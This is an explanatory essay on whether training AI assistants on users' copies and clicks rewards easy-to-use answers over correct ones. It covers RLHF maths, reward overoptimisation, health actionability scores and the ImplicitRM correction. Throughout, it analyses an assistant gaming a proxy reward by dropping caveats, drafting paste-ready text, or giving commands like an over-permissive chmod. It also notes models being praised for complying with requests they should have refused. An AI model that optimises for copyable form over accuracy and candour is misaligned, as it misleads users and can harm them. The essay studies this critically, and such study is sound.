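# Copy- and click-based rewards for AI assistants: do they favour actionable answers over good ones?

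## Copies, clicks and other user behaviour as training signals

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot run on large language models, programs that write text by assigning a probability to every possible continuation of the text so far. A company first trains the model on a very large body of text, then adjusts it so that its answers suit the people who ask. This second stage, called post-training, requires some measure of which answers are better. Paid raters provide much of that measure, but users also provide signals when they press a thumbs-up, copy a paragraph, open a link, or accept a line of code and then keep or delete it.

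Users are more likely to copy a block of code or a finished email than a warning that their plan is bad or an "I don't know". Training that rewards copying could therefore make an assistant's answers easier to use but less correct or frank. Whether it does depends first on how training turns logged actions into changes in the assistant.

### From a logged reaction to a changed assistant

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect judgments of its answers and train a separate reward model to predict those judgments. Third, they have the assistant write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI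 gives much the same account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adding that it combines several reward signals and that their relative weights shape the result.

Developers need a reward model because users react only to answers they have seen, while training generates many that no user has seen. How developers build it depends on the feedback. If people choose between two answers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between the answers' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. When the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%.

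If users react to single answers, the reward model can be an ordinary classifier. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) labelled each logged response 1 if the user had tapped a heart on it and 0 otherwise. Only about 0.1% of messages received hearts, so the team raised their share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. The model takes up to ten turns of conversation plus a response and returns the probability of a heart. Labelling responses by whether users copied them would produce a copy reward in the same way. With either signal, a 0 doesn't necessarily mean the user was dissatisfied, since many satisfied users never tap or copy anything.

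### What the training does to probabilities

An assistant trained on the score alone could drift anywhere the score happened to be high, including into nonsense. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution:

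P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a complete response. P₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives this response, and P(y | x) is its probability after ideal training. r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and exp is the exponential function. β sets how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. Z(x) is the sum of P₀ × exp(r / β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(reward / β).

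For a single response, the reward minus the penalty is r − β log(P / P₀), which equals −β log(P / (P₀ exp(r / β))). Averaged over responses drawn from P, this is −β times the divergence between P and the distribution proportional to P₀ exp(r / β), plus a constant that training cannot change. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best P is the distribution proportional to P₀ exp(r / β).

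Suppose a user asks how to add up part of a spreadsheet, and the starting model is equally likely to give a bare formula or an explanation with a caveat about blank cells. The reward model scores the bare formula half a point higher. With β at 1, the trained assistant favours the bare formula by about 1.6 to 1. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 148 to 1, so a small but consistent difference in reward can lead the assistant to give the bare formula almost every time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring responses that the starting model could give remain. Real training algorithms only approximate this optimum, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also notes.

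Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a bonus that depends only on the prompt leaves the formula's optimum unchanged. So if users copy from programming answers far more often than from conversations about grief, that alone does not change the assistant's behaviour. Only a difference in score between two answers to the same question would. But ordinary logs hold one answer per question, so a reward model has to estimate such differences from comparisons across questions. It could easily learn from programming prompts that code blocks get copied, then give them high scores on prompts where a code block is no help.

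### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgment that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a choice between two responses. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a product records in ordinary use and its developer interprets as a judgment. Researchers don't always apply this distinction consistently. Han and colleagues describe hearts as an implicit signal, but someone who taps a heart means to express approval, which makes it explicit by the definition above. Follow-up messages are harder to classify. A user who writes "the y-axis has no label" wants a better chart and isn't trying to rate the response, so most researchers count the message as implicit.

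| Behaviour | What the log records | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The user copies all or part of a response | The text was worth taking away |
| Click | The user opens a link or item in the response | The item looked relevant |
| Accept | A programmer takes a displayed code suggestion | The suggestion fitted |
| Keep | Accepted text or code is still there after a set time | It held up in use |
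| Share | The user sends the response to someone else | It was worth showing |
| Regenerate | The user asks for another answer to the same prompt | The first answer disappointed |
| Follow-up message | The user rephrases, corrects or thanks | Corrections count against the answer, thanks in its favour |
| Leave or return | The user closes the tab, or comes back the next day | The product failed, or was useful |

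Companies want these signals because they are plentiful and cheap. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at around $500,000, and much of what companies buy never reaches a final model. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free but scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1–3% of users who give them. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that copies and clicks can be collected without interrupting the user. They may also reflect what users want more authentically than paid ratings do, because paid raters follow guidelines that somebody else wrote and may have different priorities from a person with a deadline.

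Behaviour carries information about preference. Chang and colleagues used webcams to track the gaze of 59 paid workers, and recorded their mouse movements, as they questioned chatbots about topics they knew slightly. Reward models given only the text correctly predicted which of two responses a worker preferred about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%, and models trained on the resulting predictions improved nearly three times as much. Part of the signal came from scrolling, though, since readers have to move the mouse into a long response to scroll through it. The experiment also provides little evidence about clicks, which Chang and colleagues describe as nearly absent from chat products and hard to interpret where they occur.

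Follow-up messages are far more common, but the results from training on them are less encouraging. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in 109 real conversations. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise was a poor guide, since the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average and some users were praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused. Training a model to favour praised responses and avoid criticised ones could make it worse. Using the content of the complaints helped on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex questions.

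### Why a proxy can stop helping

Every signal in the table is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the one that matters. A proxy can track its target well across ordinary answers and still fail under optimisation, because a search for high scores also finds answers that the proxy overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect, made at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation. The researchers used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised assistants against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Penalising the assistants for drifting from their original behaviour worked much like stopping training early. It limited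 how much they changed, but did not improve the large model's score for a given amount of change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that don't use a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues also work through a simple case that applies to copying, in which the proxy is true quality plus some unrelated quantity, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then raises quality, on average, by quality's share of the total variance. Suppose the unrelated quantity is how easily a user can copy the text and use it. If candidate answers differ more in ease of copying than in quality, most of the gain in reward comes from ease of copying. Quality still rises, but more slowly. It would fall only if something else went wrong, for instance if the two conflicted, as they would if a caveat made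 an answer better but harder to paste. The claim that a copy reward favours answers that are easy to use is therefore weaker than the claim that it makes answers worse, and takes less evidence to support.

More data reduces random error, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the permitted drift or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The law closely fitted their tests, which used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters and up to 300,000 comparisons. On the simplest reading of their formula, going from a million comparisons to a billion raises the attainable gain by about a fifth. In their set-up, the labels are noisy but depend only on true quality. Copies also depend on other things, so even a billion of them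 would give a very precise estimate of something other than quality.

### Who trains on such signals

Only a few organisations have published accounts. Meta has described training on users' heart reactions, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described training on how users respond to its live product. OpenAI disclosed that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which it soon withdrew, included an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Wang and colleagues, several of them at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, published a method for learning from copies, but they simulated the copies from public rating datasets rather than logging them from a product.

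Among coding assistants, GitHub Copilot has the most extensive documented use of these signals. In March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from individual Copilot users who did not opt out, including outputs that they "accepted or modified". GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts business and enterprise customers. GitHub reports that earlier training on data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. Training on accepted code would be expected to raise acceptance rates, and the increase does not show whether the code was more often correct.

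There is little public information about whether large general assistants are trained on copy events. OpenAI names thumbs ratings as a reward, but mentions "usage patterns" only as something it examines in A/B tests, where small groups of users try a new version. It does not mention copying. Han and colleagues list thumbs ratings, continued conversation, the tone of the next message and next-day return as candidate signals, but not copying. Microsoft states that it does not train foundation models on prompts and responses from its consumer Copilot app, though it may use optional feedback to improve the product. These sources don't settle what companies do privately, and some privacy policies are broad enough to cover many kinds of data. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of chatbot developers' privacy policies, Google and Meta disclose that they may use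 data from their other services to train language models or personalise chatbots.

A company can also log copies without training on them. Lambert notes that preferences gathered inside a product are sometimes used to train the next model and sometimes only to compare versions. But a developer who releases whichever version users copy from most is still optimising for copying, though only weakly, because there are few versions to choose from.

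## What makes a response actionable, and how that differs from quality

Users may copy a response because it is correct, or just because the text comes in a convenient form.

Response quality is how well a response serves the user's purpose, whether or not the user can tell immediately. It includes correctness, completeness and candour. In a correct response, the statements are true and any code or calculation does what it should. A candid response tells users what they need to hear, including doubt, disagreement, "no" and "I don't know".

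Actionability is how easily a user can act on a response straight away. Copyability is the part of actionability that comes from text or code the user can copy and use unchanged. A spreadsheet formula is copyable. Directions to a pharmacy are actionable, but few people would copy them.

These definitions leave open whether the action is a good idea, so actionability and quality can come apart:

| | High quality | Low quality |
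|---|---|---|
| High actionability | A resignation email that the user asked for | A command that removes an error by opening every file to everyone |
| Low actionability | "Step 3 of your proof fails"; "do nothing yet" | "It depends on your situation", where a clear answer exists |

### Four test cases

A programmer's web application cannot write to a folder, and the programmer asks how to get rid of the "permission denied" error. The assistant replies with one line, `chmod -R 777 .`, which on Linux gives every user permission to read, write and run everything in the current folder and its subfolders. The error usually disappears, so the answer is correct in a narrow sense. But other users and programs on the machine may now be able to read passwords in those files and alter the code. A good assistant would find out which program needs which folder and suggest a command that grants only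 that access. That command may also fit on one line, so being easy to paste is not what makes the first answer bad.

The resignation email is different because the user wants the text itself. If an employee asks for an email giving 30 June as the last day, the best response is one they can send, with the right date and a suitable tone. If the notice period might run past 30 June, the assistant should still mention it, which it can do above the email without making the text harder to copy. Some people regret a message they sent in haste, but that is a problem with the decision more than with the draft.

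Suppose a student asks an assistant to check a proof in which step 3 divides both sides by x − y, although nothing rules out x = y. The assistant should say that step 3 fails and explain why, which gives the student a problem to think about but no text to paste. A polished rewrite of the proof would give the student far more to copy, and it might be correct if the theorem is true. If the theorem is false, every rewrite must contain an error, and fluent writing makes that error harder to find.

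In the medical case, a healthy adult has had lower back pain for three days after lifting a box, with no numbness, weakness or fever, and asks which scan to get. The right answer is usually none yet, since most pain of this kind improves within weeks. An answer that only says to do nothing is hard to act on. Adding a date for reconsidering and a list of symptoms that call for urgent help makes the answer both better and more actionable, but it still offers little to copy or click. A worse answer could name a scan and link to a booking page, which would give the person something to click.

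### Actionability in health information

People who write health leaflets have long dealt with this distinction. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), which health professionals use to rate leaflets and videos. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* counts materials as actionable when people from many backgrounds, including those who find health information hard to follow, can tell from them what to do. Raters score understandability separately, based on whether the same people can process and explain the key messages.

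For printed material, seven items make up the actionability score. Raters judge whether the material:

- identifies at least one action the reader can take;
- addresses the reader directly when describing actions;
- breaks actions into manageable, explicit steps;
- provides a tool, such as a checklist, wherever one would help;
- gives simple instructions or examples for any calculation;
- explains how to use any charts or tables to take action;
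- uses visual aids wherever they would make the instructions easier to follow.

Raters score each item 1 or 0. They leave out items about calculations or charts if the material has none, and the score is the percentage of the remaining points that the material earns.

AHRQ also instructs raters to ignore their own knowledge of the subject, so a leaflet that recommends the wrong dose in clear numbered steps could score 100%. AHRQ warns that a high score does not necessarily mean high quality, because the tool does not assess accuracy or comprehensiveness. The score is still useful. When the tool's developers tested it on 47 adults, people answered 76% of questions correctly after using materials with high actionability scores, compared with 63% after using materials with low ones.

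AHRQ defines an action as any recommended behaviour or instruction, so "wait two weeks" counts. The back-pain answer could score fairly well if its writer spelled out the instruction to wait, but chatbots often don't do this. In *Evaluating COPD care assistance*, respiratory physicians found three older chatbots generally accurate about this chronic lung disease but particularly poor on actionability. The study suggests that cautious responses may lose points because they avoid specific instructions. Automated fact-checking has a related problem. *CAAFC* (2026), which describes a system that checks claims and justifies its verdicts, reports that most of the justifications scoring below 4 out of 7 for actionability concerned true claims. A true claim leaves the reader with nothing to correct, so the low score reflects the verdict rather than a fault in the explanation.

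Two recent studies scored chatbot answers on both actionability and accuracy. One of them, *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), put 36 questions about a disease of the hip bone to six flagship models in English and Chinese. Orthopaedic specialists rated the 432 answers. Every model had a median accuracy of 5 out of 5, but median actionability ranged from 29% to 43%, or two to three of the seven actionability items. Actionability did not correlate significantly with accuracy or safety in either language. This is good evidence that an accurate answer can be hard to act on, but weaker evidence that accuracy and actionability are unrelated. At least three-quarters of each model's answers scored 4 or 5 for accuracy, and with so little variation a correlation would be hard to detect.

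Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, found more of a connection between actionability and quality. They put 60 questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes to five chatbots. ChatGPT generally came top on both accuracy and actionability, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, came bottom on both. Their version of the actionability score counted explaining when to seek help and listing warning signs, so it overlapped with safety more than the original does. Even so, the reviewers classed 28 of the 300 answers as unsafe or potentially unsafe, and some of these were quite easy to follow. Some said that doctors do not routinely recommend opioids, then gave dose limits and formulation options. Another recommended soaking a foot in warm water when the patient had lost feeling in it and might not notice a burn. Gu and colleagues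 conclude that actionability helps when advice is accurate and properly qualified, but is "not inherently beneficial".

### The case for counting actionability as quality

If people usually ask for help because they want to do something, an answer that leaves them with more work is worse, and rewarding actionability partly rewards quality. Usage data give this objection some support. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people at work are more than twice as likely as people outside work to use ChatGPT to complete a task or create something. OpenAI calls these requests "doing" and requests for information or clarification "asking". In an earlier OpenAI study, covered in ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, "doing" made up 40% of use and "asking" nearly half.

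Expert raters also value actionability. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026), in *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education*, scored 160 answers about what to eat and drink with braces or clear aligners. Their definition of the top grade for overall quality includes the word "actionable". ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, scored highest on both actionability and quality. The other three chatbots ranked in opposite orders on the two measures, from free ChatGPT (78% for actionability, 3.8 out of 5 for quality) to Gemini Pro (66% and 4.1), but those differences were not statistically significant. *CAAFC* cites earlier work by Eldifrawi and colleagues that found a strong correlation between the actionability of explanations and their faithfulness. This evidence suggests that actionability and quality often go together.

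The objection holds for the resignation email. A response that explained the principles of resignation letters would be less actionable, and worse for that reason. The employee can also read the draft and judge most of what matters before sending it, so the decision to copy it is fairly informed.

The objection fails for the permissions error, even though the request is a clear case of "doing". The command gets the programmer past the error but does harm they don't see. A bad command is more dangerous when it is easy to use, because more people will run it. Cao and colleagues raise the same concern about medical advice: patients may be more likely to follow clear instructions, which increases the harm if the instructions are wrong. In the proof and back-pain cases, the user wants to find out whether something is true or whether to act at all, and an answer that moves them straight to action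 can defeat that purpose.

So actionability belongs to quality when the action serves the user, and a copy or click cannot establish that by itself.

### The argument in four premises

The case against copy and click rewards can now be set out:

1. Copies and clicks depend partly on things other than response quality.
2. An assistant can add those things without improving the response.
3. Users often cannot judge correctness, or do not try to, when they copy or click.
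4. Training takes the cheapest route to reward.

If all four hold, training on copies and clicks can raise actionability without raising quality. The conclusion does not require quality to fall.

Premise 1 would be fairly harmless alone. People may copy less on a phone than on a laptop, but an assistant cannot change the device. Premise 2 matters because the assistant can control other influences. It can put a command in a code block, leave out a caveat, or draft a message when the user only asked whether to send one. Format bias (a preference for lists, bold text or length even when the content is the same) would give it more options.

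Premise 3 matters because if users checked every answer before copying it, convenient but wrong answers would earn few copies, and convenience would mostly decide between equally correct answers. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* provides some evidence. It compares 1,209 conversations in which the company's assistant, Claude, produced an artifact, such as code or a document, with 8,621 in which it did not. In the artifact conversations, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. They were also 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goals, so they were not careless about the request itself. The data are correlational, as Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* acknowledges, and users may also check code by running it, which a chat log would not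 show. The differences in checking are small, but they are in the direction premise 3 predicts.

Premise 4 follows because training usually penalises drift from the starting model. If the starting model produces some kind of answer with probability p, making it produce only that kind requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/p). Suppose that on a hard question the model gives a ready-to-use answer half the time and a correct one 20% of the time. Making every answer ready to use requires a divergence of at least about 0.7, compared with about 1.6 for making every answer correct, and the second figure is higher on questions the model rarely gets right.

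The reward may also be larger for ready-to-use form, which is easier to change than correctness. Suppose a copy-trained reward model adds 1 point for ready-to-use form but only 0.2 for correctness, because users miss many errors. If β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.5, ideal training multiplies the odds of ready-to-use form by about 7.4 and the odds of correctness by about 1.5. If form and correctness are independent at the start, the share of ready-to-use answers rises from 50% to 88%, and the share of correct answers from 20% to 27%.

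The result changes if correct answers tend to be harder to use, perhaps because they need a caveat or a clarifying question. If the totals stay the same but only a quarter of the correct answers start out ready to use, then 5% of all answers are both correct and ready, and 45% are wrong and ready. The same reward now raises the share of ready-to-use answers to 87% and lowers the share of correct ones from 20% to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the stronger claim, that copy rewards make answers worse, holds only if ease of use conflicts with correctness often enough to outweigh any preference users have for correct answers.

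An experiment on peer review comes close to testing the conclusion. *RbtAct* (2026) describes training a model to write review comments on scientific papers, using authors' replies to earlier reviews as implicit feedback on which comments had an effect. The model's comments became more actionable and specific than those of strong competing systems, while their relevance and grounding in the paper held steady. This result fits the modest conclusion but doesn't support the stronger one. Replies to reviewers are also a more considered signal than copies, since an author has to read a criticism closely to answer it. But the replies record only what authors did or promised during the review, and some promises are strategic.

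## What a copy event measures

Wang and colleagues express the idea behind premise 1, that copies depend on more than response quality, in one equation:

Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the log records a copy and 0 otherwise. Y* is 1 if the user likes the response, and T is 1 if the user is ready to act on a response they like. Because Y = Y* × T, the log records a copy only when a user both likes the response and acts on it. The log contains Y but not Y* or T. Action propensity is the probability that a user who likes a response performs the recorded action, in this case copying it. Wang and colleagues also use copying to stand for likes and shares, and the equation works the same way for clicks.

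### Why a missing copy is not a dislike

Suppose a user asks how to split the rent with flatmates whose rooms differ in size. Response A explains the usual methods and how much each person would pay under each. Response B is a message to the flatmates that proposes one of these methods. Users like A with probability 0.8, but only a tenth of those who like it copy it, since it contains little to paste. They like B with probability 0.6, and half of those who like it copy it. The copy rates are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for A and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for B.

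Wang and colleagues sort reactions into four groups. With these invented numbers, the groups have the following sizes:

| Group | Likes it? | Ready to act? | Log entry | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copy | 8% | 30% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing | 72% | 30% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing | 2% | 20% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing | 18% | 20% |

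A "negative and active" user did not like the response but would have copied it if they had. The percentages depend on Wang and colleagues' assumption that, for any given response, a user's readiness to copy is independent of whether they like it.

Of the 92 users who did not copy A, 72 (78%) liked it. A developer who labels every uncopied response 0 and trains an ordinary classifier would count all 92 as dissatisfied. The classifier would learn to predict the copy rate and score B well above A.

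People also use text without copying it. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants wrote essays, some with a chatbot's help. The study logged copying and pasting, and separately compared each essay's wording with the chatbot's responses. Direct copying was rare in every condition, but 64% to 94% of participants with chatbot access, depending on the condition, wrote essays that overlapped with its text. Some overlap could be coincidence, since everyone was writing about the same subject, but a copy log would miss most of whatever influence the chatbot had.

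The propensity to copy also varies with the kind of request. Wang and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting factual questions with open conversation, though they do not measure the difference. People copy a good factual answer because they want it in their notes or in a document, but they rarely copy a conversational reply, however much they like it, because they have nowhere to put it. Someone who asks how to comfort a grieving friend may find the answer helpful and close the window without copying anything.

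*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found no significant difference in the amount of copying between creation tasks and advice tasks. The 240 American adults in the experiment completed one kind or the other with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and about 90% of them copied something at least once. However, both groups had to submit a written answer in a box below the chat, so both had a use for the text. Outside an experiment, many people who ask for advice never write anything down. The result suggests that copying depends less on the kind of task than on whether the user has a use for the text.

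### How training can pick the less-liked response

Suppose a developer trains a model with copy rate as the reward, and the starting model gives A and B equally often. Under the exp(reward / β) rule, with β at 0.1, the gap of 0.22 between the copy rates multiplies the odds of B by exp(2.2), or about 9. The trained model therefore gives B roughly 90% of the time and A roughly 10%.

If the developer could reward liking directly, the gap would be 0.2 in the other direction, and the same training would give A about 88% of the time. The copy reward has nearly the opposite effect, with about the same strength. The average copy rate rises from 19% to 28%, while the share of users who like what they get falls from 70% to 62%, so a developer who watched only the copy rate would think the assistant had improved.

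B would have the higher copy rate even with much less than a fivefold advantage in propensity. Users like A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6, so B's propensity only has to be more than 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, times A's. If users copied B just 40% more readily than A when they liked it, training would still favour B.

The same distortion arises when developers skip the reward model and fine-tune the assistant on responses that users copied. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives the general relation, in which a response's share of copied responses equals its share of liked responses multiplied by the ratio of its propensity to the average propensity. If users see A and B equally often, A accounts for 57% of the liked responses but only 21% of the copied ones.

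### Prompt-level and format-level bias

The harm from uneven propensity depends on its source. Sometimes propensity depends only on the prompt, so every possible answer has the same chance of being copied if liked. Suppose users copy half the answers they like about programming, but only 5% of those they like about grief. If each prompt has two possible answers, one liked by 80% of users and the other by 60%, the copy rates are 40% and 30% for programming, and 4% and 3% for grief. The better answer has the higher copy rate for both prompts, so the ranking is unchanged.

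Training on copy events improves the assistant at tasks where people copy and barely changes it elsewhere. With β at 0.1, an even split moves to 73% for the better programming answer, but only to 52.5% for the better answer about grief. The propensity to copy multiplies the reward, so a low propensity shrinks the gap between answers. Adding a fixed bonus to every answer to a prompt, by contrast, would change nothing, as Rafailov and colleagues proved.

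Developers can largely fix this by rewarding the logarithm of the predicted copy rate. The propensity then adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out when those answers are compared, and the gap between 40% and 30% counts the same as the gap between 4% and 3%. GRPO, the training algorithm that Wang and colleagues use, has a similar effect in its usual form because it rescales rewards among the answers to each prompt. Neither remedy adds information, though. If 1,000 users saw each answer, the programming answers would get about 400 and 300 copies, a difference far too large to be chance. The answers about grief would get about 40 and 30, a difference chance could easily produce, and rescaling would amplify that noise along with the signal.

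Format-level bias is more serious because the propensity differs between answers to the same prompt, as with A and B. Taking logarithms does not help, since B's copy rate is still 3.75 times A's. The assistant can also exploit the difference by choosing the format that people copy more often, as premise 2 requires.

The first bias can also turn into the second if a reward model learns the link between code blocks and copying from programming prompts and applies it to other prompts.

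### Does format change how often people copy?

The largest published count of copying by format comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. As part of an April Fools' joke, Stack Overflow (2021) logged every copy on the site for two weeks, about 40.6 million in total. Visitors copied from code blocks more than ten times as often as from the surrounding text. By comparison, answers that the asker had accepted were copied about 1.4 times as often as other answers (about 6.5 copies each, against 4.8).

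Some of the tenfold gap reflects what visitors needed, because many came for code and code is tedious to retype. The gap therefore does not show that putting text in a code block makes people ten times as likely to copy it. The figures also count total copies, whereas measuring how likely readers are to copy a passage they like requires the number of copies per reader who liked it. To isolate the effect of format, a developer would have to show users the same answer with and without a code block and compare the copy rates.

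Copy buttons are one possible cause of format-level bias. Chat products often put a button on each code block, so a user can copy a command with one click but must select a sentence of prose by hand. The button cannot be the whole explanation, because visitors were selecting code by hand when Stack Overflow measured the gap in 2021. The site added a copy button to its code blocks only in November 2025 (Stack Overflow, 2025). A button could still widen the gap by making code easier to copy.

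The number of copies also depends partly on how a product records them. If it logs only button presses, it misses every sentence that users select and copy by hand, which makes prose appear less useful than it was. The GPT-4o experiment avoided this by recording both methods. It also treated events within one second of each other as possible duplicates. Stack Overflow's developers had to fix a similar duplication problem, because holding down the copy keys produced hundreds of events.

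Click data give a rough indication of how much quality can influence users' behaviour. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses logs from Asta, a set of AI tools that find and summarise research papers. Reports that a language model graded as high quality had an average click-through rate of 5.5%, compared with 3.8% for those with low grades. Users were also more likely to return after a high-graded report (62.3% against 54.7%). The paper treats clicks as a useful measure of success, partly because fewer than 2% of reports received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it concludes that quality is only one influence on what users do.

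These signals do carry information. In *Text Selections as Implicit Relevance Feedback*, White and Buscher (2012) significantly improved search results by using the text that people highlighted in result summaries. Even so, the Stack Overflow and Asta figures both support premise 1. The evidence that format itself has a large influence is suggestive but weaker, because no source here varies format while holding content fixed.

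### How the correction works

Wang and colleagues try to infer whether users like a response from whether they copy it, using a method called ImplicitRM. It adds two small networks to a language model whose weights stay fixed. One network estimates p, the probability that users like a response, and becomes the reward model. The other estimates t, the action propensity.

If a user copied the response, the method treats it as liked. If not, the method uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that the user liked it anyway:

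w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The numerator is the probability that a user likes the response but does not act, and the denominator is the probability that no copy appears. With the correct values for the two rent answers, w is 0.78 for an uncopied A and 0.43 for an uncopied B. A missing copy counts less against A because few people would have copied it anyway.

The method then trains the first network with this loss, where w is 1 for every copied response:

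loss = −average of [w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

This is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with a probability w in place of a definite label. The propensity network has a matching loss, based on the probability that the user was ready to act. Training repeatedly computes these probabilities from the current p and t, then adjusts the networks to fit them.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets of rated responses. They scored each reward model by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The naive model treats every uncopied response as disliked.

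| Dataset | What the ratings measure | Naive model | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | Overall quality | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The method's two main parts are allowing for people who like a response without copying it and learning propensities. Removing either one cut R² on PKU-SafeRLHF to between 0.65 and 0.68. The method also beat the naive model with five other base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

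The researchers then used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two assistants, and had another language model judge how safely they handled harmful requests. One assistant was based on Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Its safety score on the HarmBench test was 0.84 with the naive reward and 0.93 with ImplicitRM. Its scores on two other safety tests were also higher with ImplicitRM.

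### What the tests leave out

Wang and colleagues converted each rating to "liked" or "disliked", then simulated copies from these labels. As they describe it, the simulation assumes that the user is ready to act on every liked response, then randomly removes some of the copies. Every liked response therefore has the same chance of being copied, whether it is a code block or a paragraph of advice. The simulation includes many missing copies but no bias towards copying some formats more than others.

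If propensity is constant, a method doesn't need to estimate it separately for each response. This may explain why the best rival method on each dataset achieved more than four-fifths of ImplicitRM's improvement over the naive model without these separate estimates.

R² also exaggerates the damage from a constant propensity to copy liked responses. Suppose users like half of all responses and copy half of those they like. A naive model that perfectly separated liked from disliked responses would predict 0.5 for the liked ones and 0 for the rest, and its R² would be only 0.5. If users copied a tenth of what they liked, its R² would be −0.62, although its ranking would still be perfect. In training an assistant, halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling β and does not change which answer scores highest. Wang and colleagues report that on UltraFeedback, the gap in R² between the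 naive model and ImplicitRM shrank from about 0.65 when a tenth of liked responses were copied to 0.10 when nine-tenths were. The scale of the naive model's scores could explain much of that pattern.

This objection applies less to the safety experiment because it tested the trained assistants directly. The experiment shows that the correction can help when copies are missing at random. But it based rewards on harm ratings and tested how safely the assistants responded, so it provides no evidence about whether the method would stop an assistant from preferring easy-to-copy text.

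### Why copies alone cannot separate liking from acting

Even real logs would give the method only the copy rate, which is p times t. A's rate of 0.08 could mean that 80% of users like the response and 10% of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 80% of those copy it. More data would not distinguish between the two.

Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled learning, in which some positive cases are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. Medical records are a standard example, because many people with diabetes have no diagnosis, so a missing diagnosis does not prove that someone is healthy. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call the task "ill-defined" when the propensity is unknown and varies between cases. They note that a model can fit the data perfectly by setting every propensity to 1 and treating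 the labelling rate as the true probability. For copies, that would mean assuming that people copy every answer they like, as the naive model does. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) describes separating the propensity from the true probability as "clearly impossible in general".

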